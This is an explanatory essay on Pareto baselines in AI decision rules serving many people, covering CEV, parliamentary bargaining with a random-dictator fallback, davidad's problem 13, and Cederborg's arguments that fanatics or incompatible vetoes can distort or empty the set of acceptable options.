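# Pareto baselines in AI decision rules for many people, and why it is hard to satisfy everyone's hard constraints

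## What a Pareto baseline is

A Pareto baseline is a reference situation for judging proposals that affect a group of people. A proposal passes if nobody in the group finds it worse than the reference situation. The name comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and economists have long used the idea to judge policy changes without weighing one person's gain against another's loss. In AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems goals that people would endorse, the same test has come up as a limit on a very powerful AI that acts for everybody at once. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use the term "multi/single delegation" for arrangements like this, in which many people hand decisions to one AI system.

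### Three residents and four projects

A party is anyone whose preferences the decision rule takes into account. An option is a whole course of events the AI could bring about, including how it comes about, so building a bridge with volunteers and building the same bridge with conscripts are two different options. A preference is a party's ranking of options. Given any two, she likes one better or finds them equally good.

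Suppose Ines, Karl and Mei live in a valley, and an AI can carry out one project for them. Each scores the possible courses of events from 0 to 10 on a private scale. At first, the baseline is the valley with nothing built.

| | Ines | Karl | Mei | Passes against "nothing built" | Passes against "flood" | Passes against "grant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 6 | 7 | 6 | yes | yes | no (Karl) |
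| Footbridge | 4 | 9 | 5 | yes | yes | no (Ines) |
| Dam | 10 | 10 | 4 | no (Mei) | yes | no (Mei) |
| Orchard | 3 | 6 | 9 | no (Ines) | yes | no (Ines, Karl) |
| *Baseline: nothing built* | 4 | 6 | 5 | | | |
| *Baseline: flood* | 3 | 6 | 2 | | | |
| *Baseline: grant* | 5 | 8 | 5 | | | |

The clinic is a strict Pareto improvement because it leaves all three residents better off than if nothing is built. The footbridge helps Karl and doesn't affect the other two, so it is a weak Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. (Textbooks differ in how they use "strict" and "weak"; "Pareto improvement" alone covers both cases.) The orchard is not a Pareto improvement because Ines drops from 4 to 3. The dam isn't one either because Mei drops from 5 to 4, even though Ines would gain six points and Karl four.

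Mei's one-point loss can block ten points of gain because the test makes her baseline score a hard constraint, a requirement that no amount of benefit elsewhere can outweigh. A planner who added up the scores would build the dam, which gets 24 points against 19 for the clinic. If the planner also subtracted three points for every point that somebody lost, the dam would still win with 21. A penalty above five would favor the clinic, but the dam would win again if enough more people downstream wanted it, whereas a hard constraint would rule it out however many people wanted it.

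The test also needs less information than adding up scores does, because it only compares scores within a column. If all of Karl's scores were multiplied by a hundred, every result in the table would stay the same, but the sums would then rank the options by Karl's wishes alone. Using less information also means that the test does not distinguish a mild objection from a desperate one.

Let uᵢ(x) be party i's score for option x, and let b be the baseline. Party i's acceptance set contains every option x for which uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(b). A passing option is an available option that lies in every party's acceptance set. A Pareto improvement is a passing option for which uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(b) for at least one party. Every passing option is therefore a Pareto improvement unless all parties score it exactly the same as the baseline. The baseline itself is one such exception if it is still available.

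Changing the baseline changes which projects pass. If the valley will flood unless somebody acts, the residents' reference scores fall to 3, 6 and 2, and all four projects pass. Mei could have stopped the dam before, but now she has no grounds to object to it. If a neighbouring town has instead promised each resident a grant, the reference scores are 5, 8 and 5, and no project passes. The projects and the residents' tastes are the same in all three cases, so whoever sets the baseline decides much of the result before the parties give their views.

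The valley is a simple case, since each resident could be thinking only of herself. Scores may also depend on what happens to other people. Martin Randall worked through an example in the discussion under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post by Thomas Cederborg, the main critic of the Pareto test for AI. Randall imagined nine "heretics" and one "fanatic", each with one cake. One button makes a cake and works twenty times, and another inflicts torture. A heretic's score is the cake she gets minus the torture she gets. The fanatic's score is his own cake, plus the heretics' torture, minus the heretics' cake. Randall suggested giving the fanatic eleven more cakes and each heretic one more. Each heretic then gains a point, and the fanatic gains eleven points and loses nine, so he comes out two ahead. The plan is a Pareto improvement even though the fanatic dislikes the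 heretics getting cake.

In this set-up, the fanatic loses exactly one point for every point a heretic gains, so the only surplus to share is the cake that the fanatic eats himself. Randall conceded that the split "isn't especially fair", but the deal works because the AI can give the fanatic enough cake to offset his resentment. Cederborg responded by describing a man whose objection no compensation could offset.

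Cederborg also recommends looking at the Pareto requirement as a large collection of separate constraints, many of which concern what one person will not accept happening to another. He estimates that there are many trillions of these constraints for all of humanity. The estimate is not excessive. Eight billion people form some 64 billion billion ordered pairs, and if one pair in ten million involved such a constraint, there would be more than six trillion of them.

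### The decision rule in five steps

A rule that uses a Pareto baseline has five working parts, in this order:

1. Collect the parties' preferences. Somebody has to decide who counts as a party, and whether the AI should go by what people want now or by what they would want after more thought.
2. Fix the baseline.
3. Discard every option that at least one party finds worse than the baseline.
4. Choose among the options that remain.
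5. If no option remains, do whatever the designers have laid down for that case.

Step 4 needs its own method because the Pareto test does not determine which passing option to choose. If the baseline is building nothing, the clinic and the footbridge both pass. Ines and Mei prefer the clinic, Karl prefers the footbridge, and a vote, a lottery or bargaining could produce different results.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because, if the list is empty, there is not yet a clever AI that could find a way to fill it. Cederborg points out that the test is part of the definition of the AI's goal. Until the list exists, no clever agent is trying to make things turn out well, so nobody has a motive to bend the definitions until something passes. It would also be unsafe to let the negotiators in step 4 add options. If one side could extend the list by a clever trick, the fanatics' side could do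 the same and put punishments back on it, and individuals would lose the protection the test was meant to give them.

Designers have considered step 5 mostly for other rules. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that if an AI cannot make sense of humanity's wishes, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing. A Pareto rule could use any of these responses, but none of them restores the world in which the AI never existed, and a party may care about that difference.

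### Preferences after reflection

The same work by Yudkowsky answers the question in step 1. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in a good sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his volition. Extrapolation means working out a person's volition by predicting what they would want with more knowledge and more reflection. Arbital's reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge of the facts, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to all living people. The AI would do what they would want after extrapolation, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. For cases where they don't agree, one version of CEV uses a parliament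 of delegates, simulated negotiators who each represent one person's extrapolated preferences. The parliament comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who designed it for weighing rival ethical theories.

CEV and the Pareto test both give objections more weight than wishes, but the Pareto test goes much further. In Yudkowsky's original account of CEV, blocking a joint wish should be easier than forming one, and the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and listen carefully for a "no". The strength of a preference and the number of people who hold it still count on both sides, so a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Under a Pareto test, any one party can veto an option, even if it only slightly prefers the baseline.

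Combining a Pareto baseline with extrapolated preferences also gives the veto to a better-informed version of each person, rather than to the actual person. That version might reject options the actual person would welcome, or drop objections the actual person cares deeply about.

### Problem 13

The Pareto requirement entered the alignment debate through *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) by the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. The list pairs thirteen problems with the solutions he hopes his research programme, Safeguarded AI, will provide. In that programme, people would keep a superintelligent system in a sealed computing environment and take out only plans for limited tasks, after formally checking that each plan meets a safety specification. He estimated that all this had about a 30 per cent chance of working in time.

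Problem 13 concerns what the plans should do for people. Some plans would be "pivotal processes", interventions large enough to change the world's prospects of surviving advanced AI. davidad writes that these should be "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", both by the citizens' own lights and from a "depersonalized well-being perspective", which measures how well people's lives go regardless of their opinions. The valley table covers only the first perspective. The phrase "as close as possible" is also looser than the test in step 3, since it allows a plan that narrowly falls short. davidad developed the strict reading in the comments, when he had to explain what his proposal ruled out.

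He gives two reasons. The first is that people who would change everybody's world have an ethical duty to everybody not to make things worse. He alludes to moral philosophy here but gives no argument. The second is practical: engineers, governments and other stakeholders have to feel good about what they are working on, and they have to be able to work together "without hiding their goals". The practical reason seems stronger, because it holds even for people who reject the ethical one. A government that expects the finished system to leave its citizens worse off has good reason to obstruct the project or start a rival one.

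Another reason is that each individual gains a veto. Cederborg thinks the proposal fails, but he illustrates what it was meant to secure by imagining a majority of 51 per cent who feel that it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. An AI that must choose whatever option beats every other in a head-to-head vote would grant this wish, however weak it was. In ordinary politics, persecution can hurt the majority too, for example by starting a civil war, so a majority that barely cares will not attempt it. A powerful AI could remove that danger. Under a Pareto test, a single member of the minority can stop the plan by preferring the baseline, provided the baseline treats her decently.

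### Two baselines in one proposal

davidad's solution to problem 13 contains a second reference point, which is easy to confuse with the Pareto baseline. He would accept "differing models and specifications from all stakeholders" and then search for a Nash bargaining solution. This is the mathematician John Nash's rule for dividing the gains from an agreement: take each party's gain over what she can expect if the talks fail, multiply the gains together, and choose the option with the largest product. What the parties expect if the talks fail is the negotiation baseline, also called the disagreement point.

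Suppose the Pareto baseline in the valley is that nothing gets built, so that only the clinic and the footbridge are permitted in both of the following cases. In the first, nothing gets built if the talks fail either. The clinic then brings gains of 2, 1 and 1, with a product of 2, and the footbridge brings gains of 0, 3 and 0, with a product of 0, so Nash's rule selects the clinic. In the second, Karl has already ordered the timber, and the footbridge goes ahead if the talks fail. Karl can now count on 9 points without any agreement and will not accept the 7 that the clinic offers him, so the footbridge gets built. The dam is still not permitted, because the Pareto baseline determines what the parties may agree on and it has not changed. The change in the negotiation baseline affected how hard each party could push for a permitted project.

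davidad chose a random dictator as the negotiation baseline, a rule that draws one party by lot and lets that party choose. Cederborg objected that a party who wanted to see others suffer could use the threat of being drawn to extract enormous concessions. davidad replied that the dictator would decide only "which Pareto improvement is chosen", and he set the Pareto baseline at "no superintelligence". The dictator could not then choose to have heretics tortured, because that would leave them worse off than in a world without the AI. Cederborg granted that this was an important difference but argued that there are no such Pareto improvements for the dictator to choose from.

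## Why a Pareto requirement was added to bargaining by random dictator

Under Nash's bargaining rule, a party does better when the alternative to an agreement is worse for the others, which is why davidad restricted the random dictator.

### How the fallback shifts a bargain

Let dᵢ be the score that party i expects if the talks fail. Nash's rule looks at the options that give every party at least dᵢ, and selects the option x with the largest product of gains:

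(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

As in the Pareto test, multiplying all of one party's scores by a hundred would not change the result. But the scores need to contain more information here, because a party may have to compare an agreement with a gamble. If Ines gives three options 0, 5 and 10 points, she finds the 5-point option exactly as good as a coin toss between the other two.

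Suppose Ines and Karl must divide twelve hours of pumped water a day, and each hour is worth one point to whoever gets it. Without an agreement the pump stays off, and each falls back on a well worth 2 points. An equal split gives gains of 4 and 4, and their product, 16, is the largest of any split. Then Ines's well runs dry. An equal split now has a product of 6 × 4 = 24, but five hours for Ines and seven for Karl has a product of 5 × 5 = 25. Karl gains an hour although his well is no better than before. In this example, his share is always six hours plus half the difference between his fallback and hers.

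Now suppose Karl would flood Ines's field if they reached no agreement, and she scores that outcome at −4. His share rises to nine hours. If she scores the flood at −10, he gets all twelve, and she agrees because no water is still better than a flood. The threat can benefit Karl even if carrying it out would hurt him too. If flooding the field lowered his own fallback from 2 points to 1, he would still get eleven and a half hours in the −10 case.

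Nash's rule takes the fallback as given. If the designers of a bargaining procedure choose a fallback in which some parties can hurt others with little harm to themselves, those parties will benefit.

### From one person's doubts to eight billion people

The random dictator comes from the parliament of delegates in one version of CEV, which Cederborg calls parliamentarian CEV (PCEV). Bostrom (2009) proposed the original parliament in *Moral uncertainty* for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, acting as if an option with 10 per cent of the votes had a 10 per cent chance of winning. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this, so a majority has a reason to make concessions.

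In Bostrom's example, a person gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise total happiness. She would live mostly for herself but might donate some of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues to get this. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, called the parliament "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it was exactly right.

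Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) develops the model more fully. In their example, Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her hundred delegates, 40 count only human welfare and favour the pie, 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 reject pork on principle. If the vote were settled at random and nobody made a deal, the pie would have a 40 per cent chance of winning, and the other 60 delegates would give something up to reduce that chance. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which is the first choice of few delegates but which no delegate strongly opposes.

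The lottery is a convenient baseline for negotiation because it is what happens if the delegates make no deals. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of Bostrom's idea, called it "a fairly natural disagreement point" for this reason. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) models moral theories as bargainers inside one person and also uses a random dictator as the fallback.

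In PCEV, delegates represent people rather than theories. Each person's delegate has the same chance of winning, nobody has to measure whose wishes are stronger, and a bare majority cannot overrule everyone else. Arbital illustrates the appeal of the parliament with a vegan who wants CEV to protect animals. She should not need to seize control of the AI for that. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them, so a small group that objects strongly could use its influence on this one issue and win. davidad had a similar aim when he wrote in *A list of core AI safety problems* that Nash bargaining from a random dictator "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality".

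As Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, somebody torn between several moral theories will hardly ever find that one of them calls for another to suffer. But among billions of people, some do want others to suffer. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't engage in blackmail, but this would not help against a fanatic who really would have heretics tortured if he could, because his delegate only has to vote honestly.

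Newberry and Ord argued that the parliament resists fanaticism because a theory cannot gain influence just by assigning very high stakes to every decision. Their argument holds for the strength of a delegate's own preferences, but PCEV gives a delegate extra influence the more its favourite option would hurt everyone else.

### Cederborg's objection in numbers

Cederborg imagines a small group of fanatics who regard everyone else as a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. The fanatics would give up a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates have to bargain as if a fanatic might win the lottery, so they will vote for the lesser punishment if they prefer it to a small chance of the maximum. The lesser punishment can be horrific, as long as a superintelligent AI could think of something far worse.

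Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023. He supposes that 1 per cent of the population would like to create a hell for everybody but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. He chose lopsided numbers because he thinks most people's preferences have a "negative skew", meaning that with the same resources, an enemy can do them far more harm than a friend can do them good.

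Take one of the other 99 per cent, and let her score heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. Her expected score from the lottery is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

She would therefore rather have nothing. This means the 1 per cent "can steal the entire future", in Yudkowsky's words, by demanding all the resources in the universe in return for a promise to do no harm.

The sum depends on four assumptions:

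- The 1 per cent want hell for its own sake. If they were bluffing, they would choose something else on winning the lottery.
- The other 99 per cent are content with one another's choices, so that each scores 1 whichever of them wins. If a stranger's choice were worth only half as much to her, the lottery would come to 0.495 − 1 = −0.505, and she would be even more anxious for a deal.
- People judge gambles by their expected score, however bad the worst outcome is. To call hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good is to say that she would take nothing over a gamble between the two once the chance of hell exceeded 1 in 101.
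- The 1 per cent would rather have all the resources for certain than a 1 in 100 chance of their hell.

More generally, if a share p of people want hell, and hell is H times as bad for everyone else as heaven is good, then everyone else expects a score of (1 − p) − pH from the lottery. If their score rises in proportion to the share of resources they keep, they would give up at most a share p(1 + H) to avoid the lottery.

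| Share who want hell | Hell as bad as heaven is good | 10 times as bad | 100 times as bad | 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | all | all | all |
| 1% | 2% | 11% | all | all |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10.1% | all |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 10.01% |

A group of the same size that wanted all the resources but threatened no harm could ask for at most p, so each person who wants hell has as much bargaining power as 1 + H people who don't. The danger also grows gradually. If hell were 100 times as bad, one person in a thousand could extract a tenth of everything.

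Where the table has "all", the others would accept some suffering too. If 1 per cent want hell, and heaven is worth 1 and hell −1,000, the lottery is worth −9.01, so a guaranteed punishment worth −9 would still look like an improvement on the lottery. This is how Cederborg gets to his lesser punishment.

These figures are the most that people would give up. How much they do give up depends on the bargaining rule, and Nash's rule takes less from them than Yudkowsky's note suggests. Suppose there are ninety-nine ordinary delegates and one who wants hell, and that he would value having all the resources just as highly. If hell is 100 times as bad, Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the delegates' gains, leaves the ninety-nine with 98 per cent of the resources. They keep 89 per cent if hell is 1,000 times as bad, and lose everything only when it is about 9,900 times as bad. With Yudkowsky's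 own numbers, then, the 1 per cent take everything only if they can hold out for the best deal that the others would accept. This is a weak defence of the lottery, because nobody has a good reason to think that a superintelligence trying to make hell as bad as possible would keep it less than 9,900 times as bad.

### Are there enough people who want to hurt others?

Several readers of Cederborg's argument have questioned the two numbers. One recently commented that true fanatics are rare and their votes would count for little. The commenter also expected minds engineered for well-being to have roughly equal capacities for happiness and suffering, unlike evolved minds, whose worst suffering far exceeds their greatest happiness. The commenter was not very confident of either point.

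If capacities were equal, H would be 1, and a hateful 1 per cent could extract no more than 2 per cent of the resources. But the people whose delegates do the bargaining have evolved minds and would still fear for themselves. A fanatic who won the lottery would also have no reason to create minds that suffer only mildly. Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment includes having the AI create huge numbers of new minds, designed so that a particular heretic will care about them as much as possible, and then torment them.

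Making fanatics rarer reduces their bargaining power only in proportion. If they are ten times rarer but hell is ten times worse, the others are willing to concede almost exactly as much as before. Another commenter compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which someone gets money from a person by promising an astronomical reward with a minute probability. Cederborg replied that one person in a hundred, or even in a thousand, is not a minute probability.

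The recent commenter also guessed that no human would still want eternal torture after proper reflection, and saw little harm in excluding fanatics if some remained. Excluding people from CEV makes it harder to agree on, and groups might even go to war over what the AI should do, but the commenter thought fanatics were unpopular enough for this not to matter. Cederborg replied that the problem would remain even in a population with no religion at all, because PCEV would give the most influence to whoever was still most determined to hurt others. He had earlier described a milder case, in which a man wants everyone else punished but will settle for extra influence over distant galaxies, and gets more galaxies the more hateful he is.

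This reply shows that the rule is flawed, but not that anybody would exploit the flaw. If extrapolation left nobody with a wish to hurt others, p would be zero and the lottery would do no damage. The designers would have to be sure of this for about eight billion people, and Cederborg gives a reason why they couldn't tell from what people say now. His characters Todd and Jeff both campaign for animals. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff assumes that everybody would agree with him if they knew the facts, and when he learns that many would not, he wants them punished. Nobody could tell the two apart in a political debate, but in PCEV, whose parliament was supposed to help people like Todd protect animals, one Jeff would have more power than a large number of Todds.

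One proposed change to the rule, from others, was to put a floor under the scores so that the maximum punishment could not count as much worse than the lesser one. Cederborg agreed that the heretics would then refuse the deal, but he thought such scores would misrepresent what people care about, since a punishment that a human can comprehend is far less severe than the worst a superintelligence could devise. The floor would also have to be quite high to help, because the hell in Yudkowsky's example is only at −100.

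Another suggestion was to let people delete all knowledge of themselves from other people's minds, and to forbid any outcome that includes someone without their consent. Cederborg answered that the fanatics want every heretic punished, whether or not they remember a particular one, and would regard any AI that failed to do this as unethical.

Yudkowsky concluded that the flaw was reason enough not to start from a random dictator. Cederborg now thinks PCEV is unlikely ever to be built, because governments and companies probably wouldn't agree to an AI that gives extra power to people who want to hurt others.

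### What the restriction on the dictator changes

Without the lottery, a bare majority could again do as it liked with everybody else. davidad's clarified rule keeps the lottery but allows the dictator to choose only Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Score that world at 0 for each of the 99 per cent. If one of the fanatics wins, he can still take all the gains for himself, but he cannot push anyone below 0. Assuming that heaven is itself a Pareto improvement, which Cederborg disputes, each of the 99 per cent now expects

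0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The largest share that the others would give up to avoid the lottery falls from p(1 + H) to p, so it no longer matters how terrible a hell the fanatics have in mind. The fanatics can ask for 1 per cent of the resources, as any other group of their size could. The others now keep 99 per cent, whereas under Nash's rule they lost everything when the hell was 9,900 times as bad. Cederborg agrees in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the restriction removes the negotiating advantage of people who want to do harm.

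The restriction works only if it binds the dictator as well as the final agreement. Suppose only the final agreement had to be a Pareto improvement. If the talks failed, a fanatic could still win the lottery and create hell, so the 99 per cent would again start from −0.01. They would then accept any agreement that left them no worse off than without the AI, even if the fanatics took all the benefits.

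The restriction also protects only those who count as parties. Cederborg illustrates this with Bob, who considers half of all people heretics and wants them hurt, and Dave, an altruist who wants people's lives to go as well as possible on average. If Bob and Dave were the only parties, every Pareto improvement would make the heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better. Bob would insist on hurting the heretics, and Dave would accept it because the average would rise. The heretics could not block this because the rule would not count their preferences.

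Even when everybody is a party to the bargaining, a fanatic can do better than his neighbours, because a plan needs his consent. In Randall's cake example, the fanatic got eleven of the new cakes and would have vetoed the plan if he had received fewer than nine. He no longer gains anything by threatening torture, but the more resentful he is, the more he must be given before he consents. If no offer is large enough to win some parties' consent, the dictator may have no plans to choose from.

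## How two incompatible demands rule out every option

davidad's dictator chooses from a list of passing options, and Cederborg claims that for humanity as a whole this list is empty. His argument needs only two people out of eight billion.

### Acceptance sets that do not overlap

Write Aᵢ for party i's acceptance set and X for everything the AI could bring about. The passing options are those that X and all the acceptance sets have in common:

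P = X ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

In the valley, with "nothing built" as the baseline, only the clinic and the footbridge are in all three sets.

Adding a party can shorten the list P but never lengthen it. If two parties accept none of the same available options, P is empty regardless of what the others accept.

P can also be empty even when every pair of parties could agree. Suppose the neighbouring town has promised each resident a grant. Ines then accepts only the clinic and the dam, Karl accepts only the footbridge and the dam, and Mei accepts everything except the dam. Ines and Karl could settle on the dam, Ines and Mei on the clinic, and Karl and Mei on the footbridge, but no project suits all three. Cederborg's argument uses the simpler case, in which two parties have no acceptable option in common.

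### How one veto becomes many constraints

The formula gives each person a single condition, that the option be at least as good for her as the baseline. Cederborg prefers to break this condition into separate constraints. Suppose a man rejects any world run by an AI that lets a certain heretic go free. That is one constraint about one other person. If he feels the same way about a billion heretics, his veto contains a billion constraints, and an option has to satisfy all of them.

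Cederborg gets to many trillions of constraints because he thinks a significant percentage of people worldwide have non-negotiable opinions about the fates of billions of others.

The long list is equivalent to the original vetoes only for the non-negotiable part of what people want, although he calls the two equivalent. The fanatic in Randall's cake example has no constraint about any particular heretic. He will let all nine heretics have cake if he gets enough himself, so his veto is a single condition on everyone's shares together.

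A long list of constraints can also be easy to satisfy. An AI that punished a billion heretics would satisfy all billion of the man's constraints. The difficulty arises because the heretics have constraints too.

### Bob and Dave

In his exchange with Randall, Cederborg reduced the conflict to two people. He reused the names Bob and Dave, but Bob considers this Dave a heretic. The baseline is davidad's, a world without superintelligence.

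1. Bob holds that a mind as powerful as the AI has a duty to punish Dave. If it fails to do so, it is unethical.
2. Bob would rather have no AI than let an unethical AI determine the fate of the world, and nothing the AI could give him would change this.
3. Dave would rather have no AI than suffer the punishment, whatever the AI offered him in return.
4. In every option, the AI exists and either punishes Dave or does not.
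5. Dave rejects every option in which it punishes him, and Bob rejects all the others.
6. No option passes.

Suppose that wealth is worth 100 points to each man, that an unethical AI costs Bob 1,000, and that the punishment costs Dave 1,000.

| | Bob | Dave | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baseline: no AI* | 0 | 0 | |
| AI makes everyone rich and leaves Dave alone | −900 | 100 | no (Bob) |
| AI makes everyone rich and punishes Dave | 100 | −900 | no (Dave) |
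| AI exists but takes no action | −1,000 | 0 | no (Bob) |

Randall described Bob as valuing the existence of a non-torturing AI at "negative infinity", but a finite aversion is enough if there is a limit to how much Bob can value the AI's gifts. His aversion only has to exceed that limit.

Adding more options doesn't help, because each new one still falls into one of the two cases in step 4. The AI could satisfy both men only with a treatment that was harsh enough for Bob and tolerable for Dave. If Bob would settle for an hour in the stocks, and Dave would accept that in return for a long and healthy life, that option would satisfy both. They are unlikely to agree on a treatment if Bob has eternal hell in mind. For their demands to rule out every option, Dave has to refuse everything that Bob would regard as sufficient. Step 3 therefore matters as much as step 2, although Cederborg spends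 far less time on it. Cederborg adds that Dave's refusal could also be a matter of moral principle.

Bob sounds exotic, but Cederborg assembles him from attitudes that he considers ordinary:

- Some people have a duty to act because of the position they are in, such as a firefighter who comes across a burning building with people inside. If Allan witnesses a terrible crime and could call the police at no risk, many people would think him deeply unethical for doing nothing.
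- Bad people deserve punishment, and it is wrong to get along with them.
- Heretics deserve to burn in hell. Plenty of people have said this, and at least some of them meant it.
- It matters who determines the fate of the world, and not only how things turn out.

Bob holds all four attitudes strongly enough to turn down everything the AI could offer. Someone else could hold all four less strongly and accept some offers. But if one person in a hundred held each attitude as strongly as Bob does, and the four were independent, about 80 people out of eight billion would be like him.

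The argument also works without punishment. One person might reject every world in which a certain kind of mind is in charge, while another rejects every world in which it isn't. Cederborg points out that people can care about this for its own sake, and that their demands on whoever is in charge can be purely symbolic.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* concludes that davidad's rule is "not a coherent proposal", since the delegates would have nothing to vote on. This goes a little too far, because a rule that specifies what to do when the list is empty still gives the AI a definite instruction. But that instruction fails the rule's own test. If the AI does nothing, it has still left Dave unpunished, and Bob still thinks the world would have been better without the AI.

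### Gregg and Jeff

Cederborg had given davidad another version of the argument, about two men called Gregg and Jeff (not the Jeff who campaigns for animals). Both are deeply committed to hurting heretics, but they define "heretic" differently, and everyone, including Gregg and Jeff themselves, is a heretic under at least one of their definitions.

If the AI improves anybody's life, either Gregg or Jeff counts this as a loss. Even relieving one person's excruciating pain, with no effect on anyone else, would not be a Pareto improvement. If the AI makes somebody's life worse, that person will normally object. The only remaining options affect nobody's life, and Gregg and Jeff reject these too, because they will not tolerate an AI that neglects its duty to punish heretics.

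Bob objects to how the AI behaves, whereas Gregg and Jeff also object to the results. They would therefore block every improvement in anyone's life even if they didn't care who was in charge. But they have to be more extreme than Bob. Cederborg says it must be impossible to bribe them, even with extra influence over the far future, and accepts that such people are rare.

Economists nevertheless describe real policies as Pareto improvements. Cederborg imagines telling one of them, Erik, that his policy would be bad for people who want heretics to burn in hell, because it would make heretics' lives better. Erik would presumably reply that economic policy isn't meant to satisfy such people. He can ignore them in an ordinary political debate, because they would argue against his policy on other grounds if they argued at all. But under davidad's rule, each of them has a veto. Pareto improvements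 seem easy to find partly because economists leave out the preferences that would block them.

### What makes the cake example work

Randall used his cake example to argue that Pareto improvements exist even when some people resent others. The fanatic got eleven of the twenty new cakes, and the nine heretics got one each. The fanatic lost one point for every cake a heretic received.

Suppose he loses r points per cake instead. The same division then leaves him with 11 − 9r points, which is positive as long as r is below about 1.2. If he is more resentful than that, the heretics have to make do with less. If each heretic gets a share c and the fanatic gets the rest, his gain is 20 − 9c − 9rc, and he will consent as long as

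c ≤ 20 / (9 × (1 + r))

If r is 1, each heretic can have up to 1.1 cakes. If r is 1,000, each can have about two thousandths of a cake. The shares shrink as r grows, but if the AI can slice the cakes thinly enough, some division always leaves all ten better off. This works because r is finite, meaning that some amount of cake for the fanatic makes up for each cake that goes to a heretic.

More generally, Randall expected Pareto improvements to exist as long as the gains from an agreement outweighed people's desire to make each other worse off, though he said he had no formal way of putting this. For two people, the condition is easy to write down. Suppose Gregg and Jeff would each accept the other getting more cakes if he got enough himself. Each gains one point for each new cake of his own, but Gregg loses r points for each new cake that Jeff gets, and Jeff loses s points for each that Gregg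 gets. Gregg then needs at least r times as many new cakes as Jeff, and Jeff needs at least s times as many as Gregg. Both can be satisfied only if r × s is no more than 1.

If r is 2 and s is a quarter, the AI can give Gregg three cakes and Jeff one. Gregg comes out 1 point ahead and Jeff a quarter of a point. If r and s are both 2, no gift of cakes will be acceptable to both men, even though both rates are finite. The AI could still please both by destroying one of each man's existing cakes, since each would lose 1 point for his own cake and gain 2 for the other man's. A finite rate of exchange is enough when only one person resents the other, but not when two people resent each other strongly.

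Unlike the cake fanatic, Bob objects to the AI itself, which is part of every option, so no option would satisfy him. Nobody in the cake example cares who presses the button, so the AI could always satisfy the fanatic by giving him all twenty cakes and the heretics none. This would leave the heretics where they started and would work however large r was.

Randall suggested that even Bob would make a trade, accepting the existence of an AI that tortured some heretics and did nothing else. Perhaps he would, but the trade would harm the heretics, and Dave refuses to allow it. A party's willingness to trade helps only if the AI can offer something that no other party vetoes.

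Randall also pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. This is good evidence that most fanatics will tolerate some benefit to heretics, but the Pareto test depends on the least flexible fanatic, not the average one. Bob could buy bread from Dave every morning and still reject the AI, because he thinks only a mind as powerful as the AI has a duty to punish Dave.

### Would Bob change his mind on reflection?

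The AI acts on extrapolated preferences, and Randall doubted that Bob's preferences would survive extrapolation. He argued that heretics already go unpunished in the baseline, so Bob has no reason to object to an AI that doesn't punish them. Cederborg replied that the two worlds differ because the baseline doesn't contain an unethical AI.

Randall also argued that because Bob would have no objection if there were no heretics, his objection must be a means to some other end. This doesn't follow. Someone who expects lifeguards to rescue drowning swimmers won't complain about an idle lifeguard on an empty beach, but she may still condemn neglect for its own sake.

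His broader point is harder to dismiss. He thought his moral differences from other people came largely from experience, knowledge and reflection, which extrapolation would even out. Only his genes and the order in which he had learned things would still set him apart. He added that heresy might mean nothing to people who knew the true cosmology. If Bob wants Dave punished because he believes God commands it, learning that God doesn't would remove Bob's reason.

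Cederborg agreed that extrapolation would presumably change many people's minds, but one Bob and one Dave who keep their demands are enough to rule out every option. He also gave a reason to expect Bob's attitude to be unusually stable. To Bob, an AI that fails to punish Dave is unethical whatever good it does, just as a man who has committed murder remains a murderer whatever he does afterwards. Bob also sees a world run by an unethical AI as what Cederborg calls a Dark Future, in which bad people gain enough power to choose humanity's path. Because Bob's attitude is a value and not a conclusion from evidence, new facts need not change it.

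Randall gave two examples of what might change it: moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and coherence arguments, which hold that people should resolve conflicts among their own preferences. Cederborg answered that Bob could learn that his morality was incorrect and still not want to live under an AI whose values conflicted with his own. He allowed an exception if Bob strongly wanted to follow the correct morality, whatever it turned out to be. This exception may cover many people, since many who say that heretics deserve hell think they are stating a moral truth. Coherence arguments seem less promising, because a person can prefer no AI to an unethical one without contradiction.

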